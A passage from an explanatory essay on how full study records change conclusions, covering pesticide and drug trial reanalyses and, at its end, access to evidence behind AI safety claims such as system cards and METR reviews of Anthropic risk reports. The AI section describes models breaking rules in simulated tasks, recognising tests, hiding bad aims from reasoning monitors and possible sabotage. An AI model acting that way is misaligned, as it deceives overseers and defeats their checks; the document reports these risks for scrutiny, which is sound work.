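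In the high-dose group, the height of the cerebellum fell by 9 to 14%, about as much as the weight of the brain. But because height is one dimension, a brain that shrinks evenly by 12% in weight loses only about 4% in height. So the cerebellum seems to have shrunk disproportionately at the high dose too. Underfeeding might explain that, but the preservative can't, because the laboratory, by Juberg's account, had prepared this group together with the controls.

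The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) discussed the reanalysis with national experts in April 2019. Spain, which had assessed the dossier for the EU, had proposed 1 mg as a dose that did not harm the pups' brains. According to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), all but one of the experts instead accepted 0.3 mg, the lowest dose in the study, as harmful. They also relied on studies linking exposure before birth to lower IQ and attention problems in children. EFSA concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the conditions for approval, and the EU banned it in 2020.

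The reanalysis changed how regulators read the study, but it may not have decided the ban. EFSA could not rule out that chlorpyrifos damages DNA, and this alone would have prevented it from setting a safe intake level. In the United States, the courts have had more influence. The EPA ended all food uses in 2021 after one appeals court ordered it to act, and another court overturned the EPA's decision in November 2023, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In December 2024 the EPA proposed to end food uses again, except on 11 crops.

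### Studies that did not reach Europe

Both American and European regulators had the disputed chlorpyrifos study. Mie and Rudén (2022), in *What you don't know can still hurt you*, then found that the European dossier on the weedkiller glyphosate lacked a company study from 2001. The company had tested a form of glyphosate on pregnant rats, and their offspring moved about less than normal.

A later systematic search, reported in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023), identified 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had sent to the EPA. Nine were missing from the European dossiers. Three of the nine have since affected European decisions. For the insecticide abamectin, the missing study led EFSA to lower the safe level of intake, which will limit or end some uses, such as on apples. Mie and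 Rudén judged that four others could have an effect and one would not, and they knew too little about the ninth to say.

The companies denied breaking the law. Syngenta said it had complied with all European data requests and had produced its studies for American regulators, according to *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (2023). Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* argues that two of its studies were unfinished when Bayer applied and that a company had to report later results only if they suggested a danger. It adds that Bayer passed its studies to the firms that later bought the products. This point has some merit, because Mie and Rudén could not tell whether a study's owner or a later applicant had failed to submit it.

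Bayer's rule still lets the company decide whether its own results suggest a danger, and regulators don't always agree. For the insecticide ethoprophos, an evaluation for the EPA in January 2005 found that young males were abnormally active at every dose. European authorities assessed the same study that April and reported no effect on behaviour. The product's new owner did not include the study in its 2016 application until EFSA noticed the gap. EFSA eventually adopted the American reading, which contributed to Europe's refusal to renew the approval.

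In its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023), Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR) agreed with the researchers on the principle, recommended that companies submit every available study, and said it checks American assessments for missing ones. EFSA pointed to stronger legislation, in force since 2021, that requires companies to share all safety studies.

### MON 863 and the problem of many tests

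EFSA had responded very differently to an earlier reanalysis of rat data. MON 863 is a maize that Monsanto genetically modified to resist a beetle. The company fed it to rats for 90 days and concluded that it was as safe as ordinary maize. Greenpeace sought the full study, and in 2005 a German court ordered its release over Monsanto's objections.

Gilles-Éric Séralini and two colleagues reanalysed the data, with support from Greenpeace, in *New analysis of a rat feeding study with a genetically modified maize reveals signs of hepatorenal toxicity* (2007). They reported that males on the maize weighed 3.3% less than the controls and females 3.7% more. Blood fats were 24 to 40% higher in females, and males excreted about a third less phosphorus and sodium in their urine. The team interpreted these differences as signs of liver and kidney damage and called for longer studies.

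EFSA did its own statistical review and concluded in June 2007 that the reanalysis raised no new safety concerns. A Monsanto-funded panel of toxicologists agreed. The main statistical objection is that the reanalysis involved so many tests, a problem that Study 329 shared. The maize study had 400 rats in ten diet groups and measured dozens of things in their blood, urine and organs, in both sexes and at more than one time. If the maize had no effect, about 25 of 500 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

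Toxicologists usually expect a real effect, unlike a chance one, to grow with the dose, appear in related measurements and show up in the tissue under a microscope. EFSA did not find this pattern in the results reported by Séralini's team, which lacked the consistency of the chlorpyrifos finding. For example, the 24% rise in blood fats was in the low-dose group at week 14, and the 40% rise was in the high-dose group at week 5. Séralini's team argued that effects can differ between the sexes, which is true, but that argument lets almost any scatter of results count as evidence.

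EFSA also compared the results with those of rats that had eaten six other commercial maizes and found the differences within the normal range. Séralini's team objected that adding such varied diets widens the range and can hide a real effect. The objection was reasonable, because the fairest comparison is with the nearest unmodified maize. The study was also small, with blood results from only about ten rats of each sex per group, so it could have missed moderate effects. This is a reason to run the larger trial the team wanted, but chance findings are still not evidence of harm.

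Two later EU-funded projects, GRACE and G-TwYST, ran feeding trials of up to two years with other genetically modified maizes, MON 810 and NK603, and found no harm. These trials are only indirect evidence about MON 863, because each maize carries a different modification.

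## How often full documents change the conclusion, and objections to opening them

Reboxetine, Tamiflu and Study 329 became well known because outsiders disagreed with what the companies had published. A reanalysis that confirms a trial rarely makes news, so the famous cases can't show how often the full record changes a conclusion. Several groups have compared documents or redone analyses for many trials at once. They found that study reports contain far more information than public sources do, but that the extra information often doesn't change the main conclusion.

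### How much the public sources leave out

By 2011 IQWiG had collected full study reports on 101 trials for 16 of its drug assessments. The trials had nearly 70,000 patients, and most of the trials concerned depression or diabetes. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) compared these reports with the journal articles on the same trials and the results posted in online registries. The researchers listed 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients and checked whether each source gave enough figures to include the outcome in a meta-analysis, so a statement that there were "no differences" did not count.

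| Outcome | Number | Complete in study reports | Complete in public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1,080 | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 92 | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 215 | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 30 | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 101 | 88% | 51% |
| Withdrawals because of adverse events | 101 | 91% | 72% |
| Adverse events of special interest for the disease | 321 | 84% | 27% |

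Unpublished trials explain only part of the gap. The study report was the only source for 15 of the 101 trials, but public sources lacked complete figures on serious adverse events for 49. The other 34 had published results that omitted these figures or gave them incompletely.

The sample was not random. IQWiG considered 286 trials, and companies supplied full reports on only these 101. Forty were trials of antidepressants, including reboxetine. About three quarters of the reports dated from before 2005, and reporting rules have since become stricter. A 2007 US law requires companies to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of completion.

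Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, looked for journal articles on 594 drug trials with results on the register and found none for half of them. Some articles may have appeared later, since the unpublished trials had typically finished only about three years before the search. For 202 trials with both register results and an article, the register gave all serious adverse events by treatment group in 99% of cases and the articles in 63%. The articles were better on other points, such as how many people the investigators had screened. Where both sources gave the number of events for a yes-or-no main outcome, the numbers agreed in 27 of 31 trials.

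The orlistat study, *Reporting of harms outcomes*, found large omissions with less obvious consequences. For three of the five trials, the article mentioned at most one of the kinds of adverse event listed in the study report. Across all five, 31 of 61 kinds appeared only in the study reports. The missing events were mild or moderate, and the paper describes them as unrelated to the drug. When the researchers pooled the trials, three of the 31 differed significantly between orlistat and placebo, where chance alone would produce one or two. One was discoloured faeces, which were more common on orlistat. Orlistat works by blocking the digestion of fat, so it is debatable whether this effect was unrelated to the drug.

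The omissions mattered more for side effects that doctors already knew about. For six of these, including faecal incontinence, the estimates from articles and from study reports differed so much that their confidence intervals did not overlap. Articles and study reports almost always agreed when both gave a figure, so the estimates probably differed because several articles gave none.

### Does more detail reveal more bias?

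Reviewers usually rate each trial's risk of bias, for example by asking whether patients could have guessed their treatment. In *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) planned to compare their ratings of the same Tamiflu trials at three levels of detail: journal articles, the core reports that Roche released first, and the full study reports. Too few of the trials had their own articles, so the researchers could compare only the core and full reports, for 14 trials and 130 ratings.

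| Risk of bias | Core reports | Full reports, as published | Full reports, with "unclear" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26 | 88 | 24 |
| Unclear | 42 | Not allowed | 64 |
| Low | 62 | 42 | 42 |

In the published comparison, 34 of the 62 "low" ratings for risk of bias became "high", but much of the change came from the reviewers' strict rule that any gap in a full report counts as high risk. When they also tried allowing "unclear" ratings, at a peer reviewer's suggestion, only 12 of the 62 became "high", and the total number of "high" ratings fell slightly. The full reports mostly made the reviewers less certain about the trials. Some of the difference could also be due to a change of raters, since an external reviewer had rated the core reports, while the Cochrane group rated the full ones itself after years of dispute with Roche.

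Full reports can also make trials look better. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared study reports on trials of the painkiller diclofenac, averaging 181 pages, with articles averaging 13. The reports showed that the companies had randomised and blinded all the trials properly. The articles omitted some of these details, so a reviewer relying on the articles would have marked the trials down for faults they did not have.

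### How often the answer changes

*Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials* (Hart, Lundh and Bero, 2012) added unpublished results from the FDA's files to the meta-analyses in nine published systematic reviews. Each review covered a different drug that the FDA had approved in 2001 or 2002. Hart and colleagues expected the added data to make the drugs look less effective, but of 41 estimates of benefit, 19 fell, 19 rose and three stayed the same. All 34 statistically significant benefits remained significant, and four of the other seven became significant.

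Most of the changes were small. The median change was 11% for estimates that fell and 13% for those that rose, with ratios measured on a logarithmic scale. A risk ratio of 1.50 would typically move to about 1.43 or 1.58. The exceptions included the antipsychotic aripiprazole, whose estimated benefit fell by 53% on one symptom scale and rose by 166% on another.

This is good evidence that unpublished data seldom overturn the conclusion that an approved drug works. Reboxetine could not have entered the sample because the FDA had refused to approve it, so the results provide little evidence about drugs like it. Seven of the nine reviews compared the drug with placebo, so the results also provide little evidence about whether one drug is better than another. Only one of the meta-analyses concerned harm, and its estimate of harm increased when the unpublished data were included.

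Hart and colleagues also cite earlier, less reassuring work. In antidepressant trials, including unpublished data lowered the estimates of benefit and raised those of harm. A study of Cochrane reviews found that correcting for selectively reported outcomes reduced the estimated effect by at least 20% in about a quarter of reviews.

*Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), a survey in *JAMA*, found 37 published reanalyses that used individual participant data to address the original trial's question. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. Nine implied treating more patients, one implied treating fewer, and three pointed to different patients. In the famous cases, the reanalyses mostly supported treating fewer. One possible reason for the difference is that entirely independent researchers did only five of the 37, and investigators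 who reanalyse their own trial may be hoping to find more people who benefit. The general rate is probably below 35%, because reanalyses that confirm the original result are harder to publish.

Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, avoided this problem by starting from the trials. They requested the data behind all 37 eligible trials in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that require authors to share it. They received usable data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two others contained discrepancies that did not affect the conclusion, including one in which the investigators had counted repeated events in the same patient as if they had occurred in different patients. The last trial's article did not explain its methods well enough to repeat the analysis.

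None of the 16 trials Naudet and colleagues could check had a wrong conclusion. With so small a sample, the true rate of wrong conclusions could be as high as about 20%. Investigators who are confident of their results may also be more willing to share their data, and 26 of the 37 trials had no industry funding. The largest limitation is that the investigators had already coded and cleaned the data they shared. If someone had recorded a suicide attempt as "emotional lability", as in Study 329, the reanalysis would have reproduced the error. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite Study 329 as an example. The reanalysis also covered only main outcomes, not side effects.

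More recent work has not produced a better estimate. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, a 2026 case study, points out that trials started by academic investigators usually get no independent check like the FDA's. It gives one example of the FDA's check changing a conclusion. An article had reported less major bleeding with the painkiller celecoxib than with similar drugs, based on six months of results. The protocol specified a year, and the FDA's one-year analysis did not confirm the benefit.

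These studies cannot be combined into a single rate, because each sampled something different. They suggest that a reader who knows only that some data are unpublished should not assume that the published conclusion is wrong. There is much less evidence on harms than on benefits, and public sources leave out a great deal about harms. The records of Study 329 were also most misleading about harms.

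### What the regulators feared

When Doshi and colleagues published their account of the Tamiflu negotiations in April 2012, five European regulators replied in the same journal with *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They agreed that trial data are not commercial secrets and called the limited access of the time "neither desirable nor realistic" to maintain. They thought the largest benefits might come from software that chooses a treatment by matching a patient's health record with trial data. But they objected for several reasons to putting everything online without conditions.

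The regulators' objections depend partly on their definition of "clinical study report", which included the complete electronic data on every participant. In a reply that October, Wieseler and colleagues pointed out that the E3 guideline requires patient listings but not a database. It is much easier to run hundreds of tests, or to combine details that identify someone, with a database than with a long document. Wieseler and colleagues feared that arguments over databases would delay the release of documents, so they proposed settling the two questions separately. This was sensible because most of the regulators' objections are much weaker when applied to documents alone.

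The first objection was patient privacy. Eichler and colleagues saw a small risk that someone would publish personal details by accident, and a small risk that a reader could identify a patient in anonymised data, especially in a trial of a very rare disease. They thought good standards could deal with both. The first risk is real, since three of the 19 datasets that Naudet and colleagues received contained birthdates, and one of those also gave postcodes. Yet none of the investigators who withheld data gave privacy as the reason. *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* (Naudet, Siebert and colleagues, 2021) cites survey evidence that patients seem willing to have their data shared if researchers do it responsibly and securely.

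For the difficult cases, Wieseler and colleagues suggested removing the patient listings and releasing the rest of the report. This protects patients, but readers of Study 329 needed the listings to see which events the company had renamed. Even small redactions can matter. Roche had combined two Tamiflu prevention trials with very different rates of influenza on placebo, and Jefferson and colleagues could not separate them because the company had blacked out the trial centre numbers. Where listings are too sensitive to publish, letting approved researchers read them under supervision would preserve most of their value.

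The regulators also doubted that independent analysts are disinterested. They argued that academics want to publish, to be noticed and to defend positions they have already taken, and that "more often than not, ego trumps money". Several of the reanalysts of Study 329 and PLATO had a stake in the result. But Eichler and colleagues gave no evidence that ego outweighs money, and in the survey of flu drug reviews that Heneghan cited, financial ties were associated with favourable verdicts. Wieseler and colleagues replied that reviewers who use journal articles have the same motives, and that institutions can reduce the problem by checking for conflicts of interest and publishing their methods. A stronger but expensive remedy is to have two teams work separately, as Yale did for the bone graft protein.

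An analyst who wants to find something in a large dataset can keep testing until something appears, and readers who see only that result can't tell how many tests came before it. The regulators suggested releasing data only to people who have first submitted a full analysis plan. This works better if the plan is public, because then anyone can compare it with the final article. In Naudet's reproduction study, for example, the team registered a plan under which a difference of more than 2% would count as a failure to reproduce a result. After a few reanalyses they decided that this rule was sometimes meaningless and replaced it with a judgment about whether the conclusion still held. The new rule is more lenient, but readers know about the change and can allow for it.

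Reviewers can't write an analysis plan that covers findings nobody expects. The Cochrane reviewers noticed Tamiflu's apparent effect on antibodies only while reading the study reports. Forbidding unplanned analyses would have kept that result out of the review, so it is better to allow them and label them clearly as unplanned.

The regulators worried most about false alarms, in which a misleading reanalysis frightens patients into stopping a drug or refusing a vaccine. They had already dealt with meta-analyses that were flawed or contradicted by later evidence, and they cited official reviews of tiotropium, an inhaled lung drug, and of a group of blood pressure drugs suspected of causing cancer. The danger is real, but closed files do not prevent it. The first, alarming estimate for rosiglitazone was based on group totals, and it fell when individual data that GSK later shared were used.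 False reassurance also injures people. Wieseler and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx and a class of heart rhythm drugs, which harmed tens of thousands of patients. Regulators could reduce false alarms by promptly publishing an assessment of any alarming reanalysis, as the MHRA did for reboxetine and EFSA did for MON 863 maize.

Regulators, unlike academics, also have a legal duty to decide in time, even when the evidence is uncertain. This is a fair reason not to judge a decision by evidence that arrived years later, but a weak reason for secrecy, because Eichler and colleagues were discussing only drugs that regulators had finished assessing. Outsiders who read the files then cannot delay the original decision, though they may create pressure to reopen it.

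Finally, the regulators asked whether independent researchers would accept the inspections that companies routinely undergo, and wanted publicly funded trials to be equally open. In a 2019 survey of funders with data-sharing policies, described by Naudet and colleagues, 59% of trials with commercial funders had a registered intention to share individual data, compared with 12% of trials with noncommercial funders.

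### What outsiders can read now, and how many do

The EMA became more open, but not steadily. In 2013 a European court ordered it to limit access after two drug companies sued, according to *Reporting of harms outcomes*, and it adopted its final policy in October 2014. Under that policy it began publishing study reports on its website in October 2016, without waiting for requests. It suspended most of this work in December 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in September 2023, starting with drugs that contain new active substances. Health Canada has published similar documents since 2019. Both regulators release the main report, the protocol, the statistical methods and a blank case report form, but generally not the individual patient listings. Without those listings, an outsider could still find a switched outcome or a weak definition of pneumonia, but probably not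 a suicide attempt recorded under another name.

The FDA publishes its own reviews but does not routinely publish companies' study reports. In 2018 it began a pilot programme to do so, released documents on one drug, the prostate cancer treatment apalutamide, and ended the programme in 2020.

Access to individual participant data depends mostly on companies and investigators, and their promises are unreliable. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. For 334 of them, the investigators declared that they would share data, but only two datasets were available on a journal's website. Investigators promised to put data from 89 trials in a repository, but had done so for only 17, mostly because the rest were under embargo until regulators approved the product. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials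 Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before the medical editors' data-sharing policy with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and sharing.

Outsiders also leave much of the available data unused. Figures from two large repositories, YODA and Clinical Study Data Request, suggest that most datasets are never requested or never lead to published results. Naudet and colleagues offer several explanations: applying is cumbersome, some data come without the labels needed to interpret them, and the trials on offer may be small or badly designed, while large and important ones are often missing.

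Reading the documents also takes a long time. Jefferson and colleagues needed the equivalent of one researcher working full time for six months to work out which Tamiflu trials existed and how they fitted together.

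## What outsiders can see of the evidence behind AI safety claims

Like drug companies, AI developers publish short summaries and keep most of their fuller records internal. An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that a model's risks are low enough for a given use, together with the evidence the developer offers. Most readers know such claims only from the system card, the developer's summary of a new model's tests and risks.

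### From the transcript to the system card

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model will break a rule to finish a job. It runs the model through 1,000 simulated office tasks, and the model breaks the rule in 12 of them. The transcripts record what the model wrote and did, often including the reasoning it wrote out before acting. A grading program checks the transcripts but catches only eight of the 12 cases, so the rate in the table of full results is 0.8% instead of 1.2%. In an internal risk assessment, staff combine this figure with many others and argue that the risk is low. In the system card, the developer might say only that violations were rare.

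Only someone who reads the transcripts can find the other four cases. The transcripts might also show that the model often guessed it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring.

| Record | What it contains | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs | Everything the model wrote and did in each test | The developer's staff, and outsiders to whom the company gives samples |
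| Full results | Scores for each test and each version of the model | The developer's staff, and sometimes officials or invited reviewers |
| Internal risk assessment | The argument from the results to a conclusion about risk | The developer's staff and invited reviewers |
| Redacted risk report | The same argument with passages removed | Anyone, if the developer publishes one |
| System card | A summary of tests, results and safeguards | Anyone |

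### One release in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The *System Card* (2026) rates the risk from automated AI research as low. It raises the rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card refers readers to an August risk report for more detail.

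The public version of that report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is long and has a section on its own limitations. It covers models the company had not released, apparently including one it calls only "Model 2". Some of what it discloses is unflattering, as the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by the model Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave access to internal messages, documents and code. That review might catch mistakes, but it is not independent.

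Anthropic withheld some passages from its public report, and one omission made a claim sound more certain. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the claim was less certain. The central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 "seems plausible". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

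Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate but left out the doubt about whether its models had crossed a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

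METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures include improvement from every cause, whereas Anthropic's statement was about the contribution of AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, the factor due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, and the ends of the interval become 1.4 and 2.4. Anthropic's claim, "Not yet by a factor of 2", may therefore be true, but this evidence doesn't establish it. METR's data also run to October, some weeks after Anthropic made the claim.

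### Who may read what

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, mostly to officials.

| Rule or agreement | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A report on each model that could pose large-scale risks | A summary, if the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models, and reports of serious incidents | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model |
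| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Information on safety practices, much as in California |
| UK AI Security Institute's agreements | Whatever the company agrees to share | Whatever the institute and the company choose to publish |

The EU's code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is the only one of the four that explicitly covers transcripts. Each report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, a company can't send only the flattering ones, but five would probably miss a fault that appears in 1% of transcripts. The officials who read the samples have to keep them confidential, and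 developers can remove commercially sensitive material from the public summary.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could compare the two versions, but SB 53 gives the public no right to do so. It also exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law.

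New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it gave nobody access to anything in 2026.

The British institute tests models before release, but it is not a regulator and can't compel a company to take part. The government's published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe cooperation in general terms and are not legally binding. Anyone can ask the government for test results under the Freedom of Information Act, but any of the act's exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests and national security could apply.

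Developers also make their own disclosure promises, which outsiders can check only against public dates and documents. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, for instance, argues that the company broke its own policy over an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence is that launch partners seem to have received the model well before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had not published when the partners got access, so the argument had to rely on hints such as their testimonials.

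### The American framework and the records request

An executive order once required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). In June 2026 he signed a new order that created a voluntary version. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. The government uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify.

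The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The export controls are the strongest evidence for this, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its market has good reason to agree to a request.

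The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the government tested for or what it found.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the US government's AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the nonprofit's website. The first release, of 132 pages, came within two weeks. Almost all of it was redacted, apart from the names of two officials, as Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

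Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

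| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privilege for internal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

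The government's case for withholding is strongest for the messages, because it says the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret, including any that only set out the procedure. The government wrote that it could not release any part of the records separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

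As of December 2026, no public-records request appears to have produced a developer's safety test results. Protect Democracy's lawsuit doesn't directly test whether one could, because the group asked for the rules of the government's review, not the results. Public-records laws also cover only what public bodies hold, and most of the evidence is in company files. Requests are slow too, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record high in the 2025 financial year.

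### Reviewers who saw the unredacted report

Outsiders have learned more when invited to review the evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations and concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

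METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail the access its reviewers had. On 20 August 2025 a small METR team received the full draft of the report with the proposed redactions. It later received a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. The team could also question Anthropic's staff and talk to Apollo Research, another group that had tested an early version of the model.

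METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company had not trained the model directly on its written reasoning, for instance by penalising it for writing about deception. Such training could teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions without giving them up, and their absence from its reasoning would then be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

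This is the clearest benefit of the review, and it came from a follow-up question. The unredacted draft alone would not have revealed the problem, because the company didn't know about it when it gave its first answer. Other checks were weaker. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts would contradict those answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

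METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disagreed with parts of the argument, and rated three of its objections as significant:

- A model might pursue simple bad aims without writing any reasoning about them, so monitors that read the reasoning could miss them.
- The model might recognise a test without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative.
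- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by changing its report, so the final documents show less disagreement than there was. Readers know this only because METR published the counts.

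METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication but made no changes. METR wrote that it informally understood this check as a way to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions. It could comment on the redactions, which it found small, clearly marked and justified on balance, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions. METR's review does not mention payment.

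### Wider access and heavier redaction in 2026

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's reports in 2026. In March METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in a broader risk report from February, which had no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR later updated both published reviews because Anthropic had revised the reports.

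In a pilot in February and March, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that other companies used internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of METR's findings, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as participants. This change of scope is useful because companies usually publish a system card only when they release a model, and their staff may have been using the model for months by then.

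The deepest access came later in the year, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. The free use is a small benefit compared with a fee. The larger pressure on METR is probably that Anthropic decides whether to invite it back.

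The terms were also stricter in effect. In 2025 the redactions were to Anthropic's own report, and METR's review was published unchanged. This time Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers can't judge how much of the redacted material fits it.

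METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These rights prevent a company from quietly removing an inconvenient fact and presenting the rest as complete, but they don't let anyone else repeat the analysis. That matters here because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it, and other researchers who might have read it differently could not see it.

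## Whether the drug cases carry over to AI safety claims

Readers who distrust a system card because of what happened with Tamiflu or reboxetine are arguing by analogy. The argument runs:

1. Published summaries of drug trials departed from the full record in known ways.
2. They did so because the company that stood to gain from a favourable result also produced, selected and summarised the evidence.
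3. AI developers are in the same position.
4. Outsiders with full access to AI developers' records would therefore find similar departures.

### How well the premises hold

In the drug cases, public sources left out much of what the study reports contained, but adding the missing material seldom overturned the finding that a drug worked. By analogy, a system card probably leaves out a lot, but its main conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. There is more reason to doubt claims about harms, however, and these include AI safety claims.

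Commercial interest explains some of the departures. GSK's internal paper on managing the spread of its paroxetine results leaves little doubt about its motive. But the summary articles on the publicly funded STAR\*D trial also switched outcomes, and the diclofenac articles left out details that would have made the trials look better. Short articles and loose record-keeping also distort results, and would do so even in an AI company where nobody wanted to mislead. The argument therefore doesn't depend on bad faith, but without bad faith the errors could make an AI system look either safer or less safe than it is.

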